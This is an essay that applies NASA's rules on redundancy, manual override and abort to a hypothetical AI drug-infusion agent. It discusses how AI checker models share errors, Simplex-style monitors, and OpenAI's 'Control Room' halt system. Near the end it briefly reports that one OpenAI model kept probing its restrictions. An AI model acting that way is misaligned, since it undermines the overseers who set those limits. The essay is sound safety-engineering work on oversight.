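Schnock, Dykes and colleagues (2017) give a very different impression in *The Frequency of Intravenous Medication Administration Errors Related to Smart Infusion Pumps*. They checked 1,164 infusions at ten American hospitals against the doctors' orders and found errors, including breaches of hospital policy, in 60% of them. Only one error caused harm, and that was temporary. Even with no deaths or permanent injuries in the sample, the true rate of such outcomes could still be as high as 1 in 389 infusions at 95% confidence. These were also spot checks, and not only in intensive care. Neither study measures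 how often a nurse's adjustments of norepinephrine kill or disable a patient over a whole run, and until someone does, regulators can't use "no worse than people" as a threshold.

The standard also depends on which people the agent is compared with. An agent that matches a nurse with four patients may be worse than a nurse with two. If the regulator compares the agent with the care a hospital now provides, the hospitals with the fewest nurses per patient will have the easiest test to pass. A better comparison is with the care a hospital could realistically provide without the agent, including by using newer pumps and alarms.

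An average can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, nurses would harm 10, spread evenly, and the agent would harm 8. Six of those 8 are among the 1,000 patients whose charts contain unusual abbreviations. Nurses would have harmed about one person in that group, so the agent is safer overall but six times as dangerous for those patients.

The comparison with human care is still worth keeping as a minimum, because an agent that does more harm than realistic alternatives shouldn't be used in patient care, but it doesn't seem sufficient. The agent's estimated risk leaves out hazards that nobody has foreseen, while the record of human care already includes the harm from most such hazards. A regulator should therefore ask for a clear improvement over human care, check it separately for groups that might do worse, and require the maker to remove any further danger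 it can at reasonable cost.

### Consent and signatures for the infusion agent

The infusion agent has no equivalent of a NASA crew, who both operate the spacecraft and face the danger. The nurse operates the equipment, but only the patient is in danger.

A patient who is awake and clear-headed resembles a private passenger. Before the patient signs a consent form, the doctor should explain that an AI agent will adjust the drug, how it can fail, what its record is, and that a nurse can do the job instead. The agent's maker should write the list of hazards because it knows the agent best. Most patients with septic shock are too ill to consent, so a relative or legal representative would have to decide, often within minutes. If nobody is available, doctors can give accepted emergency treatment without consent, but this probably should not extend to a new AI agent. The FDA allows emergency trials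 without consent only under strict conditions, including that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. That would be hard to argue when a nurse can adjust the same drug by hand.

Consent justifies a looser threshold for private passengers, but it is too weak to do so here. The regulator would have to set the threshold, and a patient or relative should not be able to sign to allow an agent that fails to meet it. For a hazard without a reliable backup, such as a misread note, the hospital could copy NASA's procedure. An independent safety reviewer would sign that the evidence supports using the agent, and a senior intensive care doctor would accept the remaining risk on the patients' behalf. That doctor should have no part in buying the system or meeting the unit's budget.

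The public, in this example, is the patients elsewhere in the unit who are not on the agent. If its alarms draw nurses away from them, they bear some of the risk without benefiting. Asking for their consent would make little sense, since refusing wouldn't protect them. The regulator should limit their risk to close to the FAA's 1 in a million, and the hospital's chief executive should sign a statement that the unit has enough staff to meet that limit. Nobody could confirm such a small risk by counting deaths, but the hospital could at least check that nurses reach these patients as quickly as they did before the unit started using the agent.

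## Backups that do not fail together, and the human as one of them

The infusion agent's designers should leave little remaining risk for the doctor to accept on the patients' behalf. NASA pursues the same aim with failure tolerance, its rule that a crewed system must survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event.

This rule complements the limit on the chance of losing the crew. According to NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024), a guide to flight computers and the networks between them, a designer who only had to meet that limit could claim that a part was too reliable to fail. Under this rule alone, the designer could add a backup and still leave the total risk too high.

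### Surviving one failure

Designers can't choose how a part will fail. NASA complains that some designers consider only parts that stop working, when a part that does the wrong thing can be more dangerous. Likewise, if the infusion agent crashes, an alarm can sound at once, but if it gives a wrong dose, it looks like it is working normally.

The guide's example is a lander with three laser altimeters. Three flight computers each receive all three readings, confirm with each other that they have the same numbers, and use the middle one. If the altimeters read 100, 102 and 900 metres, the computers use 102. A single faulty altimeter can't give them a badly wrong altitude, because the middle reading either comes from a working altimeter or lies between the readings of two working ones.

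For parts exempt from the rule, such as the wall of a pressure vessel, engineers can instead build in a wide margin, inspect the part at set points in manufacture, or run one unit harder than any in service so that it wears out first. These substitutes would be hard to use for AI. An engineer who knows the highest load on a beam can make it 40% stronger than that load requires, but nobody knows how to give a language model a 40% margin against misreading a note.

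Backups also add weight and use power, and NASA shares Gerstenmaier's concern that the added complexity can make the whole system less safe. An abort system doesn't count as a backup, because it rescues the crew from a catastrophe without preventing it.

### Why identical backups fail together

In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause, such as a fire, a design defect or a maintenance mistake, disables several parts or copies. Even a small share of such failures can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose a part and its identical backup each fail on 1 mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 mission in a million. If 5% of failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both fail on about 1 mission in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. A third copy would barely help, because the same cause would disable it too.

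Boeing's Starliner showed in 2024 how backups can fail together. As the capsule approached the space station, its software detected faults in five thrusters and shut them off, and the capsule briefly lost full control of its movement. SpaceQ, summarising the investigation that NASA published in February 2026, lists probable causes that the thrusters shared: propellant vaporising on its way to them, deformed Teflon seals restricting the flow, and a guidance system that demanded a lot of firing. Spare thrusters of the same design gave little protection against these problems. The crew recovered four of the five and docked. A thruster on another part of the capsule failed during the later uncrewed descent, and NASASpaceflight (2026) notes that Starliner landed without full fault tolerance in that set of thrusters.

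NASA's remedy is *dissimilar redundancy*, a backup built differently from the primary system so that one cause is less likely to disable both. The technical standard gives the example of the Russian Soyuz capsule, which normally steers during re-entry by rolling to direct the small amount of lift it generates. If the primary attitude control system fails, the capsule can switch to a *ballistic* entry, which does not need that system. The capsule then spins and falls without steering, and the crew feels roughly twice the usual force.

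A dissimilar backup can still depend on something that has no backup. When a Soyuz brought the sixth station crew home in 2003, a failure switched it to ballistic entry and it landed short of the target area. The capsule could not give the recovery teams an accurate location, so the crew waited in what NASA calls a survival situation. Engineers then added a location system, which worked when another Soyuz made a ballistic entry in 2007. The standard also warns against running the power for every backup through one conduit, because a single cut would disable them all.

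A backup is also useless if nothing triggers it. NASA tells analysts to assume that self-tests and watchdog timers, which detect when a computer stops responding, catch fewer than half of all faults. In one example with a primary and a backup computer, a model that assumes perfect detection predicts 62% higher reliability over a year than a model that allows for missed faults. A watchdog would be even less likely to catch an AI agent misreading a note, because the agent would still respond on time.

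### Containing software nobody can prove safe

Copies of the same program share every bug. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, two identical guidance units received a number too large for their software to convert. The backup shut down, the active unit followed within a tenth of a second, and the rocket broke up. NASA's Space Shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a program that a different company had written. The astronauts could switch to the fifth with a button, though they never had to in flight.

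Writing the software twice does not guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran the versions through a million tests. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain. The students had presumably found the same parts of the problem difficult.

NASA's standard says that for complex software "it is very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". NASA therefore requires the crewed system to be able to limit the damage if critical software behaves dangerously, including by producing wrong outputs, rather than relying on proof that the software has no faults. How the system does this depends on the phase of flight and on the *time to effect*, the time between a failure and the harm it causes. If that time is short, the protection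 has to be automatic.

This rule seems to suit AI well because it does not depend on understanding how the software works. The rest of NASA's software requirements fit AI less well. Bosch (2026) finds that no standard governs the use of AI in the control computers of crewed spacecraft, in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Spaceflight Safety-Critical Systems*, a thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The space station's standard for such computers, SSP 50038, does not cover systems whose outputs are probabilistic, whose workings are opaque, or whose behaviour depends on training data.

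Bosch proposes classifying AI systems by properties such as how predictably they fail, and restricting each class to a safe operating envelope. The thesis applies the idea to life-support systems and checks it against standards from other fields. This is a sensible start, but comparing standards can't show that the restrictions would prevent an accident.

NASA has begun to ask about AI in its reviews. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a checklist of evidence, calls for proof that officials approved every use of AI in flight software before deployment, and that the confidence levels shown for critical AI decisions are correct. The second is harder to prove, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers in conditions its training didn't cover.

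### A simple monitor around a learned component

The closest match in AI design to NASA's containment rule is Simplex, a pattern engineers developed for control software before modern AI. A complex, unverified component runs the system while a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to the simple component when that state nears the edge of a region engineers have defined as safe. Aerospace engineers call this approach *runtime assurance* and have studied it for aircraft and spacecraft.

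In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) extend the pattern to a system of many AI agents. Learned models propose actions, fixed rules can veto them, and a validated physics calculation makes the final decision. They argue that a second language model is a poor judge of the first because it often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots. They conclude that language models should not make consequential safety decisions at all. They work for the company that sells the alternative, but the measurements below independently support their point about shared blind spots.

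The pattern works only if someone can define the safe region and the simple component can recover from the point where it takes over. The monitor also needs its own source of information, because if it reads the same faulty sensor as the AI, it will not detect the fault.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, found a need for this independence in a much simpler system. Their neural network uses electrical measurements to identify which of a few kinds of LED lamp are connected to an aircraft's electronics. If one error made it miss all the emergency lights, the cabin could be dark in an evacuation. In their safety assessment, they therefore called for dissimilar redundancy in parts of the emergency lighting.

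Safety nets take containment further by listing every error in advance. They apply to aircraft collision avoidance, where the table of correct responses is too big for the computers on current aircraft. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory, but with some errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran their networks on every point in the table and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

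They tested two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined sizes of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB fit on current flight computers, which have up to about 512 MB. Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the real system would need, but this overstates the savings because the real system covers many more situations. For the simplified versions, plain tables storing only the correct advice, at one byte per situation, would take about 2 and 35 MiB. Each would be smaller than the corresponding Safety Net and need no neural network.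 The full version of the turning system has roughly 20,000 times as many situations in each part of its table, so compression could well be worthwhile there, but the study doesn't show that.

At every point in the table, the combined system is still guaranteed to give the correct advice, however poor the network is. Between points, it rounds to the nearest one, and the study does not establish whether that is safe. The infusion agent has no such table, so its designers could not use this method.

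### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Where no table exists, developers often ask a second AI model to check the first. The second model is a dissimilar backup only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or a basic design, and when they are more accurate. As both models become more accurate, the second may therefore catch a smaller share of the first's mistakes.

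*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. The study gave 15 open-weight models a set of true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

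The reason is in the formula for how often two models are wrong together. If they err at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. When both models are often wrong, that term is large, and reducing the correlation doesn't affect it. For a safety-critical agent whose errors are rare, the second term matters far more. Suppose the infusion agent and its checker each misread 1 note in 100.

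| Checker | Correlation | Both misread the note | Agent's errors the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Model from another family | 0.26 | 1 in 374 | 73% |
| Model from the same family | 0.36 | 1 in 273 | 63% |
| Copy that always agrees | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0% |

Diversity therefore helps more here than in the experiment, but a checker that misses a quarter of the errors is still a weak backup. The correlations come from simple factual claims and could be higher or lower for rare misreadings.

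Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The correction for repeated patients in the earlier trial example gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

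*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting works badly when most of the voters share a misconception. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All of them were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. On science questions without multiple-choice options, the rate of shared failure was 12.7%. The mathematics result rests on only 17 problems, and some of those might have a wrong official answer, which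 would count against every model at once. Even so, a designer should measure how often all the backups fail together rather than infer it from pairs.

People seem to differ from each other much more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were older, including GPT-4o, but the result suggests why engineers would want a human among the backups. A person has learned about the world differently from any model, and can look at the patient.

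### When manual control counts

NASA requires that the crew be able to override the highest-level automation, such as automatic aborts and changes of flight mode, as long as switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. This condition matters because some systems change too fast for a person to take over safely.

The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft and control which way it points. Ideally, they would do this through a separate control system that avoids the failed automation entirely. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and send commands straight to the flight controls. NASA says explicitly that choosing between options the guidance offers does not count as manual control. If the guidance has the wrong position for the spacecraft, all of its options may be wrong too.

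NASA requires that the crew have manual control, and the displays or windows to use it, in every phase of flight when the spacecraft can be steered. The exception is roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb after launch, where the safe path is so narrow that a pilot could only follow the guidance. NASA doesn't expect the crew to do everything the computer does. An astronaut probably could not operate each valve that feeds an engine, but can use a throttle that moves all of them.

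SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA's inspector general doubts whether the agency is ensuring that SpaceX's Starship lunar lander will meet the manual control requirement. According to the audit, as quoted by ArcaMax, NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company is "meeting the intent" of the requirement, which the inspector general calls a key element of the lander's certification. As of March 2026, NASA had not decided what manual controls Blue Origin's lander would have.

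Controls also have to be easy to use. NASA measures this with the *Cooper-Harper scale*, on which test pilots rate a vehicle from 1 to 10 after flying a specific task. They ask first whether they can control the vehicle, then whether they can do the task adequately with a tolerable workload, and then whether the vehicle needs improvement. A rating of 1 to 3 means it is satisfactory as it is, and NASA requires this during manual control when nothing has degraded the controls. A rating of 4 to 6 means the pilot can do the task but has to compensate for deficiencies, which NASA may accept after a failure or for a very difficult task. A rating of 10 means the pilot will lose control during part of the task.

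The system must also tolerate at least one unintended action by an operator, including someone in mission control, without a catastrophe. It must still do so after any single system failure, when people are busiest and most likely to make mistakes.

A human backup can also share parts with the system it backs up. When Starliner lost full control near the station, a pilot would have had only the same working thrusters as the computer.

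### How well people take over

NASA asks for evidence that the crew can complete a procedure before the failure takes effect. For AI, this means asking whether people notice the error, still have the skill to correct it, and have time to do so.

People have trouble noticing an AI's errors when it is usually right. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%, against 85% for those whose advice was unaltered. All 44 doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone evidently did not prevent the problem. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that a person who sees the AI's answer first is a less independent check than the low correlations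 among human forecasters imply.

Engineers of space systems have begun to treat over-reliance on AI as a separate hazard. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* sets out a safety argument for an AI system that monitors a robotic arm in human spaceflight. The argument must cover the possibility that operators become complacent because they trust the AI to watch for danger.

Skill can fade as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months of its introduction. The study was not randomised, and the centres were doing far more colonoscopies by then, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. It is still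 a warning for anyone relying on a person to do by hand what the AI usually does.

The time people need depends heavily on what they were doing before. In a 2019 review of 129 experiments on automated driving, most of them in simulators, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 3 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or tablet. These times mostly measure how soon drivers touch the controls, which may be well before they understand the situation. A nurse who has to leave another patient needs much longer. Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they typically took about ten minutes to respond to a monitor alarm outside intensive care. The nurses had good reason not to rush, because fewer than 1 alarm in 100 needed any action.

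Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has some similar requirements. It will require the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them in a safe state. It also says those people should be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

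NASA's rules demand more than Article 14 in the areas that matter for a backup. Article 14 does not require a way to run the process by hand, a rating of how easily people can take over, or a test of whether they can do so in time. It does call for a warning about over-reliance, but 20 hours of training did not remove that tendency in the Pakistani trial. The article covers products ranging from recruitment software to medical devices, so it could hardly specify handling ratings, but technical standards for particular uses could.

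### The infusion agent's backups

Applied to the infusion agent, NASA's rule would require that no single failure kill or permanently disable the patient. This table shows a possible design, which doctors and engineers would have to test.

| Failure | Backup that could count | Backup that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the bed and the pressure reads too high | A cuff on the patient's arm, and a switch on the bed that blocks dose reductions until a nurse has levelled the sensor | A second arterial sensor on the same stand |
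| The agent misreads a note and lowers the dose | A simple fixed program in the pump that limits how fast the dose can fall and raises it again if the cuff reads low | A second copy of the model |
| The agent crashes | A fixed-formula controller that takes over automatically | An alarm with nobody free to answer it |
| The pump or drug line fails | A second pump with its own drug supply and line | A second pump feeding the same line |
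| The nurse types 40 instead of 4.0 | A limit in the pump that the nurse can exceed only by a separate, deliberate step | A request to be careful |

Using the middle of three readings, as the lander does, would not help with the raised bed if all three sensors were on the same stand, because they would all read too high by the same amount. The fixed-formula controller is built differently from the agent, but it would also act on the wrong reading if it used the same arterial sensor. The cuff moves with the patient, so raising the bed doesn't affect it in the same way. Cuffs are less accurate in shock and measure only every few minutes, but one could still reveal a large error.

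A second copy of the model would catch an occasional random slip, but it would tend to misread a confusing abbreviation the same way as the first. A model from another family might catch most such errors. The maker could count this backup when calculating the risk to the patient, but it would not meet a rule that requires the system to survive the failure every time.

The fixed program does not have to understand the note. If it lets the agent reduce the dose by no more than 10% every five minutes, halving the dose would take seven reductions, or about half an hour, and the cuff could take a reading before each one. The limit would also slow some reductions that the patient needs, so doctors would have to weigh that delay against the protection.

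The nurse does not count as the required backup, partly because the central screen shows the same false pressure that misled the agent. A nurse who sees a steady 65 has no reason to walk over to the bed. The nurse is also the only backup for four patients. If a faulty update affected all four agents at once, and the nurse reached the first patient after four minutes and spent four minutes with each, the last would wait 16 minutes. If harm began after ten minutes, the nurse would reach two of the four too late.

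According to NASA's software handbook, the functions that keep a crew alive must not depend on help from the ground or the crew, and designers should consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated. A nurse with both hands busy at another bed is effectively absent. The patient needs adequate blood pressure to stay alive, so under this rule the automatic backups would have to maintain it without the nurse.

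Hospitals should still keep the nurse as an extra protection, because a person at the bedside can notice dangers that no designer listed. The nurse would need a dial or keypad that sets the pump's rate without going through the agent. A screen that only let the nurse accept or reject the agent's suggestions would not be manual control in NASA's sense.

The maker could have nurses use a version of the Cooper-Harper scale to rate taking over from the agent in a simulated unit, while looking after three other patients. Each nurse would also need to work regular shifts adjusting the drug by hand. This would lose some of the agent's benefit, and the hospital would have to test how many shifts are needed to keep the skill.

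## Abort: a tested way to safety

The infusion agent's backups protect the patient only against failures its designers thought of, and the backups can fail too. NASA faces the same problem with rockets, so besides failure tolerance, it requires a way to abort the mission, and it wants evidence that the abort will work.

### What counts as an abort

NASA defines an abort as a forced early return to Earth when failures or an uncontrolled hazard prevent the mission from continuing and the crew must come home to survive. The crew lands in the part of the spacecraft that would normally bring it home. In an *escape*, the crew leaves that part because conditions are getting worse too quickly. The Gemini capsules had ejection seats for escape.

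A *safe haven* keeps a crew alive until rescuers arrive, the danger passes or someone repairs the fault, but the crew still needs a way home. Space station crews shelter in their docked capsules when debris is due to pass close by.

A crew can also come home early using the usual engines and procedures, for instance after one of two cooling systems has failed. NASA lets a program count this kind of return towards failure tolerance, even though it may look just like an abort from orbit. It does not let a program count a system that exists only for launch aborts.

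### The rules for the climb to orbit

Before launch, the crew must be able to leave the vehicle and reach a safe haven without help. From the pad to orbit, they must be able to abort if the rocket loses all thrust or loses control of its direction or path. SpaceX's Dragon meets the abort requirement with eight engines in the capsule, which NASA says can fire at any time from when they are armed on the pad until orbit.

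The vehicle must also monitor the rocket and start the abort automatically if it detects an imminent catastrophe, because a person would usually react too slowly. Each program decides what to monitor. NASA concedes that some failures give no warning and that no abort system can save the crew from every failure, so it asks for the best possible chance of survival.

The crew and ground control also each need their own trigger, since they probably have more information than the automatic system. In September 1983, a fire under a Soyuz rocket at Baikonur burned through the cables that should have carried the abort signal, and the two cosmonauts had no trigger. Ground controllers sent the command by radio, and the escape rocket pulled the capsule away seconds before the launcher exploded.

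If officials order the rocket destroyed to protect the public, the abort must start automatically, and the destruction must wait until the capsule has had time to get clear. The crew can normally cancel an automatic abort, under the same condition as other manual overrides, because a false alarm would otherwise make them abandon a working rocket and go through a dangerous manoeuvre.

In later phases, the crew must be able to return from Earth orbit, from the journey to the Moon and from lunar orbit without help from the ground. NASA wants the crew to be able to abort at any moment during the descent to the Moon, but the program decides how much of the descent the abort capability covers. The standard has only a placeholder for the climb back from the Moon's surface.

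An abort also includes the time after landing, when the capsule has to keep the crew alive until the recovery team arrives. NASA notes that this wait may be harder to predict than the wait after a normal landing.

### Why an abort is not a backup

A launch abort can't count as a backup because losing the rocket is already a catastrophic event, even if the capsule escapes. NASA doesn't count fire extinguishers either, because a fire can grow too large for them. Coming home early after a cooling failure can count because it prevents the catastrophe.

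This rule stops a company from making up for a bad rocket with a good abort system. A rocket that failed on 1 launch in 10 would fail ten times as often as the invented capsule's, yet pose the same calculated risk to the crew if its abort system failed on only 1 attempt in 200. But it would take 598 successful aborts in a row to show with 95% confidence that the abort system was that good, and SpaceX and Boeing have flown three abort tests between them.

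### How SpaceX and Boeing tested theirs

On 6 May 2015 SpaceX fired the abort engines of a Dragon test capsule from a platform at Cape Canaveral. The engines burned for about six seconds, and the capsule rose 3,561 feet before landing in the sea under three parachutes (NASA, 2015). One engine underperformed (Davis, 2015), but the capsule completed the whole sequence. Jon Cowart, who managed the partnership for NASA, said the test was valuable for checking the computer models, which "still can't beat a flight test".

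SpaceX tested the harder case, an abort during flight, on 19 January 2020. A Falcon 9 rocket followed the path of a normal flight to the space station, according to *SpaceX aces Crew Dragon launch abort test, destroys rocket on purpose*. About 84 seconds after liftoff, near the point of greatest aerodynamic pressure, the capsule fired its engines and pulled away. NASA (2020) reports that the separation, engines, parachutes and landing all worked, and that the rocket broke up as planned. But SpaceX had arranged the abort command in advance, so the test provided little evidence that the capsule would recognise a failing rocket in time.

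Boeing tested Starliner's abort system from a stand in New Mexico on 4 November 2019. NASA said the test was meant to show that the systems worked together, not only separately. The engines worked, but only two of the three main parachutes opened. That day, Boeing (2019) called this "a deployment anomaly, not a parachute failure". Three days later, Boeing said the test had confirmed that two parachutes were enough.

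The cause of the parachute failure in Boeing's abort test is more worrying than the result. A pin that should have linked a small pilot parachute to the main one was not through its loop. A protective sheath covered the pin, so nobody could check it by eye just before the test, according to *Boeing Traces Parachute Anomaly to Misplaced Pin, Releases Test Video* (2019). Boeing later found the mistake in photographs taken during assembly, and NASA said the company was checking its next capsule for the same problem. Workers could make the same mistake on two parachutes, and the test did not show that one would be enough.

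Boeing never flew an abort test during a launch. NASA let each company choose how to show that its capsule could escape during the climb, and Boeing relied on analysis. The test in New Mexico and wind-tunnel work supported that analysis, including tests of Starliner models in very fast airflow at NASA's Ames Research Center. As the first crewed flight approached, NASA and Boeing were still working to close the requirements on abort analysis.

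Analysis can cover every moment of the climb, while SpaceX's flight covered only one, so SpaceX also has to rely on analysis for the others. But the flight let SpaceX compare its predictions for a high-speed abort with a real one, which Boeing could not do. Aircraft makers have a similar difficulty. Ariosto reports that models are often not accurate enough to replace the flight tests that certification requires, and that nobody knows how large the models' errors are.

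### A real abort and an explosion

On 11 October 2018 a Soyuz carrying the American Nick Hague and the Russian Alexey Ovchinin aborted about two minutes after liftoff. One of the rocket's four side boosters had failed to separate cleanly and hit the central stage. The Soyuz had already dropped its escape tower, as it does on every flight, so smaller motors on the shroud around the capsule pulled it clear. Both men landed unhurt. If the tower had been the only escape system, the crew would have had no way to get away from the rocket.

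Soyuz crews also survived the two earlier launch failures listed in NASA's standard, so they have now survived all three. At 95% confidence, three successes in three attempts are still consistent with an abort system that works only 37% of the time.

Abort systems also create dangers. In April 2019 a Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand just before its abort engines were due to fire. The explosion hurt nobody. According to Wikipedia's *Crew Dragon In-Flight Abort Test*, SpaceX had planned to refurbish this capsule, from its first uncrewed flight, for the launch abort test. SpaceX's investigation found that a leaking valve had let liquid oxidiser into the helium lines. When the system came up to pressure, the helium drove the liquid into a titanium valve, which caught fire. SpaceX replaced the valves with sealed discs that burst open when the engines need pressure.

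On a crewed flight, those engines and their propellant sit next to the astronauts even if nobody ever needs them. Suppose an abort system destroys the capsule on 1 flight in 5,000, a risk of 0.0002. The invented capsule is still much safer with the system, which lowers the risk from launch failures by 0.0095. If the rocket failed only once in 10,000 launches, the same system would lower that risk by only 0.000095 while adding 0.0002, so the crew would be safer without it. The Shuttle's designers reasoned much like this when they rejected devices for stopping the solid boosters. Their reasoning was valid, but it depended on the boosters being reliable.

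### What an AI agent needs in order to abort

For an AI agent, an abort means ending its task and moving to a *safe state*, in which people are out of danger after the agent has stopped acting. An abort needs a detectable trigger, a safe state to go to, and enough time to get there, and it must be possible in every phase of the task.

The abort trigger should depend on what is happening to people or equipment, not only on signs of trouble in the model. A rocket's monitor can detect a loss of thrust without identifying the cause. Likewise, a patient's monitor can detect falling blood pressure without detecting that the agent has misread a note. The stopping mechanism should also work without the model's cooperation, since IT Brief New Zealand reports that one OpenAI model kept probing restrictions where earlier ones tended to stop. That was not a test of stop orders, however.

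Stopping a program that only writes text is usually enough to make it safe, provided nobody has acted on the text yet. For an agent that acts, the safe state depends on what it was doing. An agent that stopped halfway through moving a hospital's allergy records to a new database might leave doctors with gaps in both the old database and the new one. The safe state would be to have the old database complete and back in use. The safe state must also last without the agent until someone can take over, just as a capsule that lands in the sea must keep its crew alive until rescuers arrive.

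The time requirement is a simple sum:

time to detect + time to decide + time to reach the safe state < time until harm

An abort that takes one second is useless if detecting the problem takes an hour and the harm begins after ten minutes. The total time needed to detect a problem and abort can also change from one phase to the next, so a developer who tests only the longest phase may miss the one with the least time to act.

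Some tasks may have a phase with no safe state. If a robot surgeon develops a serious fault halfway through joining two blood vessels, it can neither continue safely nor simply stop. NASA has not solved this problem for Moon missions, but it makes programs justify each phase of flight that has no abort or backup. An AI developer should at least have to identify such phases before certification and show what protects people during them.

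### When cars stop in the wrong place

Engineers of driverless cars call their safe state a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. Two incidents in San Francisco show that choosing one can be hard.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again.

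The car therefore caused the additional harm by leaving a spot that was safer than the place it was trying to reach. The software chose the wrong safe state because it was wrong about what had happened. Pulling over would have made sense after a minor side impact, because another driver might hit a car standing in a traffic lane. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to such crashes, including by staying stopped in some cases.

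On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stayed still in the road for too long, adding to the congestion. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Waymo suspended its service.

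A stopped car may be safe for its passengers and still block an ambulance. If a patient died because of the delay, Waymo's injury record would not include the death, since the car would not have been in a crash.

A power cut is also a common cause, because it makes many cars request help at once. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, which is plenty on a normal day, and the power cut produces 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next will wait 15 minutes. A test with one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well. Testers need to trigger the abort for the whole fleet at once to find out whether the safe state still works.

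### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has built a system to stop its models during research, one of the controls in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. In a separate post, *Control Room*, OpenAI says that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that the output also stops if the system itself goes down.

A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. A monitoring system sends the job's identity to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and reject the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that have not yet expired. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs that use its most advanced models, while the company's public services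 have separate arrangements for shutting models down.

An important strength of this design is that the stop doesn't depend on the model or on code that each researcher has to write. The stop prevents the model from choosing any further actions, but it doesn't reverse what the model has already done, and a program that the model has started elsewhere could keep running. Cutting off the output also doesn't put a patient, a car or a power station into a safe state.

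The 35 seconds are also only the last part of the time it takes to stop a job. In one September case, monitoring detected a problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A faster halt would have saved almost no time unless someone had also decided sooner. OpenAI now has the monitoring system stop some jobs automatically, which should help more than a faster halt.

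Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the task. A car at 25 miles per hour travels about 390 metres in 35 seconds. For the infusion agent, which adjusts the pump every few minutes, that delay would often be tolerable. Stopping the model by default when it loses its connection to Control Room would be a bigger problem. For a research job, this wastes some computing time. If bedside agents depended on a similar system, one outage could stop them in every hospital at once, and each patient would need a pump that could keep working without them.

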